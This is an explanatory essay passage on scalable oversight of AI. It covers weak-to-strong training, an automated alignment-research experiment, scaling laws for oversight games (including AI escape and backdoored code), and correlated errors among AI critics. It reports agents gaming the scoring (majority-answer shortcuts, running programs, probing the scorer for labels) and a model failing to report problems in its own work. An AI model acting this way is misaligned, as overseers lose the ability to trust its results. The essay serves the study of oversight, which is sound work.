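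Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a strong model that reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

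A student can surpass its supervisor because it may already be able to tell good answers from bad ones, and needs the supervisor's labels mainly to learn which distinction people care about. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered, the student may still learn the right rule, because that rule fits the labels better than any other simple one. But if the supervisor regularly prefers longer answers, the student may learn to prefer them too.

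In this method, people provide the labels. They don't need to be experts, but they have to be right more often than chance and not keep making the same kind of mistake. The second condition is hard to guarantee on tasks that people don't understand well.

### The April 2026 experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better methods of weak-to-strong training. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and the student model had four billion. Both had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

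Two researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in another five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the agents could invent new methods and submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them on the test questions. Some of their success could have come from fitting their methods to those questions.

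To check for this, the researchers tried the two best ideas on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best idea recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where the human result was about half that. The runner-up recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The agents had evidently found an idea that worked beyond the original set of questions, but they couldn't be relied on to find such ideas.

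The improvement did not carry over to a production-scale model. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the agents' better ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, performance rose by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They tried only this idea, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, and they suspect the problem was their simple method of extracting the larger model's opinions. The agents' methods might still work on large models, but no one has shown this.

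The agents also cheated. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it instead of learning from the supervisor. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others discovered correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

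The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem, wrote the scoring system and inspected the methods. Without that inspection, some of the agents' cheating would have counted as progress. Anthropic argues that the main difficulty in such research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them. It reports that it has since had Claude train models to do better on public tests of failures such as deception and flattery. That work is useful only to the extent that the tests measure what people care about.

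### How far behind the overseer can be

Oversight with AI help may still fail if the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it oversees is too large. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of success depends on that gap. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer against an opponent. They measured the models' general ability by their Elo scores, a rating system from chess, on a website where people compare models' answers. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

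| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a disguised opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the overseer succeeds about half the time in debate. That is much more often than in the other games, but picking an answer at random would work about as well, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the debate. Success in the other games falls further as the overseen system gets stronger.

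These estimates already allow for "nested" oversight, in which people trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps in capability make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues find that, between equally capable players, if the game favors the overseer, several small steps help, but if it favors the opponent, a single step seems best.

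Even a small risk adds up if it recurs. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of permanently escaping oversight, and a company releases one every four months. The chance that oversight survives falls below half after a little over two years. With a 1% risk per generation, that takes about 23 years.

The percentages in the table are rough because they come from simplified games between models that researchers had instructed to play a role, and because they depend on extending trend lines to larger gaps. The trends are more encouraging in debate, where stronger models were better judges but not much more persuasive debaters. In the coding game, stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers, though mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to spot. An organisation could therefore improve its chances by choosing forms of oversight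 in which ability helps the overseer most.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate and its alternatives for agents in practical use. Some of the best results come from mathematics, where a supervisor can check each step, but open-ended work often lacks checkable steps.

### When the helper makes the same mistakes

A critic is useful only if it notices errors that the first AI missed. Suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of tasks and a critic catches 90% of its errors. If a person handles every objection correctly, 0.5% of tasks still end up wrong. But if half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the critic shares, it catches none of those and 90% of the rest, so the final error rate is 2.75%.

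AI models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If errors have correlation r, averaging n equally good forecasts is worth as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

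n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.3 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, which would be typical for people, they are worth about 3.6.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixed groups of AI judges did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The problem may also get worse as models become more capable, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

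One reply is that a critic doesn't have to be fully independent to help. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a copy of the model that had produced the solution, and it still reduced the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* mentions users who found that Claude Opus 4.5 had not reported glaring problems in its work but identified them immediately when asked. A model can miss errors because it isn't looking for them, and a critic with the same knowledge can catch those.

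People can also use several models to find disagreements instead of taking a vote. On 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. A lawyer who studied the questions on which the models disagreed might recognise a correct answer that the vote would have rejected. This wouldn't reveal misunderstandings that all the models shared. To find those, the overseer needs evidence that doesn't come from a model's judgment, such as the result of running a program or a supplier's statement of what it is owed.

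### Who checks the helper?

If people can't tell whether an AI's work is right, it is unclear how they would know whether an AI that critiques it is right. Adding another AI to check the critic doesn't solve this, because people would then need to know whether that AI is right. Transformer describes a worry that models used to shape their successors could pass on their blind spots, so that an instruction to check work carefully gradually turns into an instruction to make the work look carefully checked.

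But people can test a critic without judging everything it says. The wholesaler could give it 500 old invoices, including 50 the firm knows are wrong, and count how many of the 50 it identifies and how often it objects to correct ones. As with any test on easier work, the firm then has to assume that the critic does about as well on the invoices nobody understands.

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person checks an AI's claims, and the guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs a check incorrectly. If a check passes 20% of false claims and the person makes a mistake in 10% of checks, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time. It survives three independent checks less than 3% of the time, but if the same misunderstanding undermines all three, it could still survive 30% of the time.

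Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, hopes to avoid having people check superhuman work directly. Transformer reports that he wants to build an AI that is about as good as human researchers at AI safety research, and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning a system smarter than people. Human experts could check such an AI much as they check one another, and it would then work on aligning smarter systems.

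This is a reasonable way to make the first step smaller, although thousands of copies of a human-level AI could still produce more research than people can read. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, argues that good behaviour in limited chatbot roles is very little evidence of how more capable and independent models will behave. People would need evidence from the research itself, including how well the AI does on problems whose answers it hasn't seen.

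### Whether the help weakens the reviewer

A bookkeeper who works with an AI critic practises judging objections but gets much less practice at finding problems that nobody has pointed out. The help could therefore add to the loss of skill that many people expect from relying on AI. She might also let AI judge the objections for her. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that people were increasingly passing such work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of human oversight.

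People may also learn how to use an imperfect assistant by working with it. Participants in the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues said they learned to trust the assistant on facts and distrust its arithmetic. They also learned to ask for definitions and individual facts before asking for an answer, because a wrong answer could influence them. But their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, even though they saw the correct answer after each question.

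The studies of critics and debate measured people's judgments over short periods, so they don't show whether a reviewer would be better or worse after a year of such help. An employer could find out by occasionally withholding a critic's correct objections and counting how many of those errors reviewers find alone. If reviewers found fewer over time, the employer could have them examine some of the work before seeing the critique.

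### Overseeing goals, tests and institutions

If all these methods reach their limits, people may still oversee AI without judging its individual outputs. For example, if nobody at the wholesaler can check the invoices any more, the owner can still require the AI to pay what the firm owes, on time, and never to send money to an account that the supplier hasn't confirmed by telephone. She can test it by sending forged invoices through the system and asking 50 randomly chosen suppliers each month whether the firm has paid them correctly. She can also hire an auditor who is independent of the AI's manager and has the power to freeze payments.

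This could be meaningful oversight, because it would change what happens when the AI goes wrong in a way the tests reveal. But it wouldn't stop a particular bad payment. To prevent mistakes the firm can't let happen even once, the owner would have to limit what the AI can do, for example with a cap that the bank enforces.

Medicine already does something similar. Regulators approve some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show whether patients who take them do better than those who don't. The Swedish mammography trial tested AI-supported screening in the same way. The approach is much less useful for one-time decisions, such as whether to let an AI design a successor that people can't easily withdraw.

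Judging goals and tests also takes more skill than it might seem. The agents in the April experiment got high scores in ways that had nothing to do with what the researchers wanted to learn. Someone had to look at the methods to notice this, so people who oversee an AI through tests still have to read some of its work. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' ideas, in far less time than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect ideas to eventually become hard to verify if developers reward only results, and suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

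An organisation that oversees AI this way should be open about what its people do and don't check. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting the tested reliability of a given combination of people and AI, along with the human work it requires and its cost. It also notes that a legal requirement for human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the checking. The wholesaler's bank, for example, might feel safer hearing that a bookkeeper approves every payment than that an auditor tests the system every month, even if the bookkeeper can't understand what she approves.
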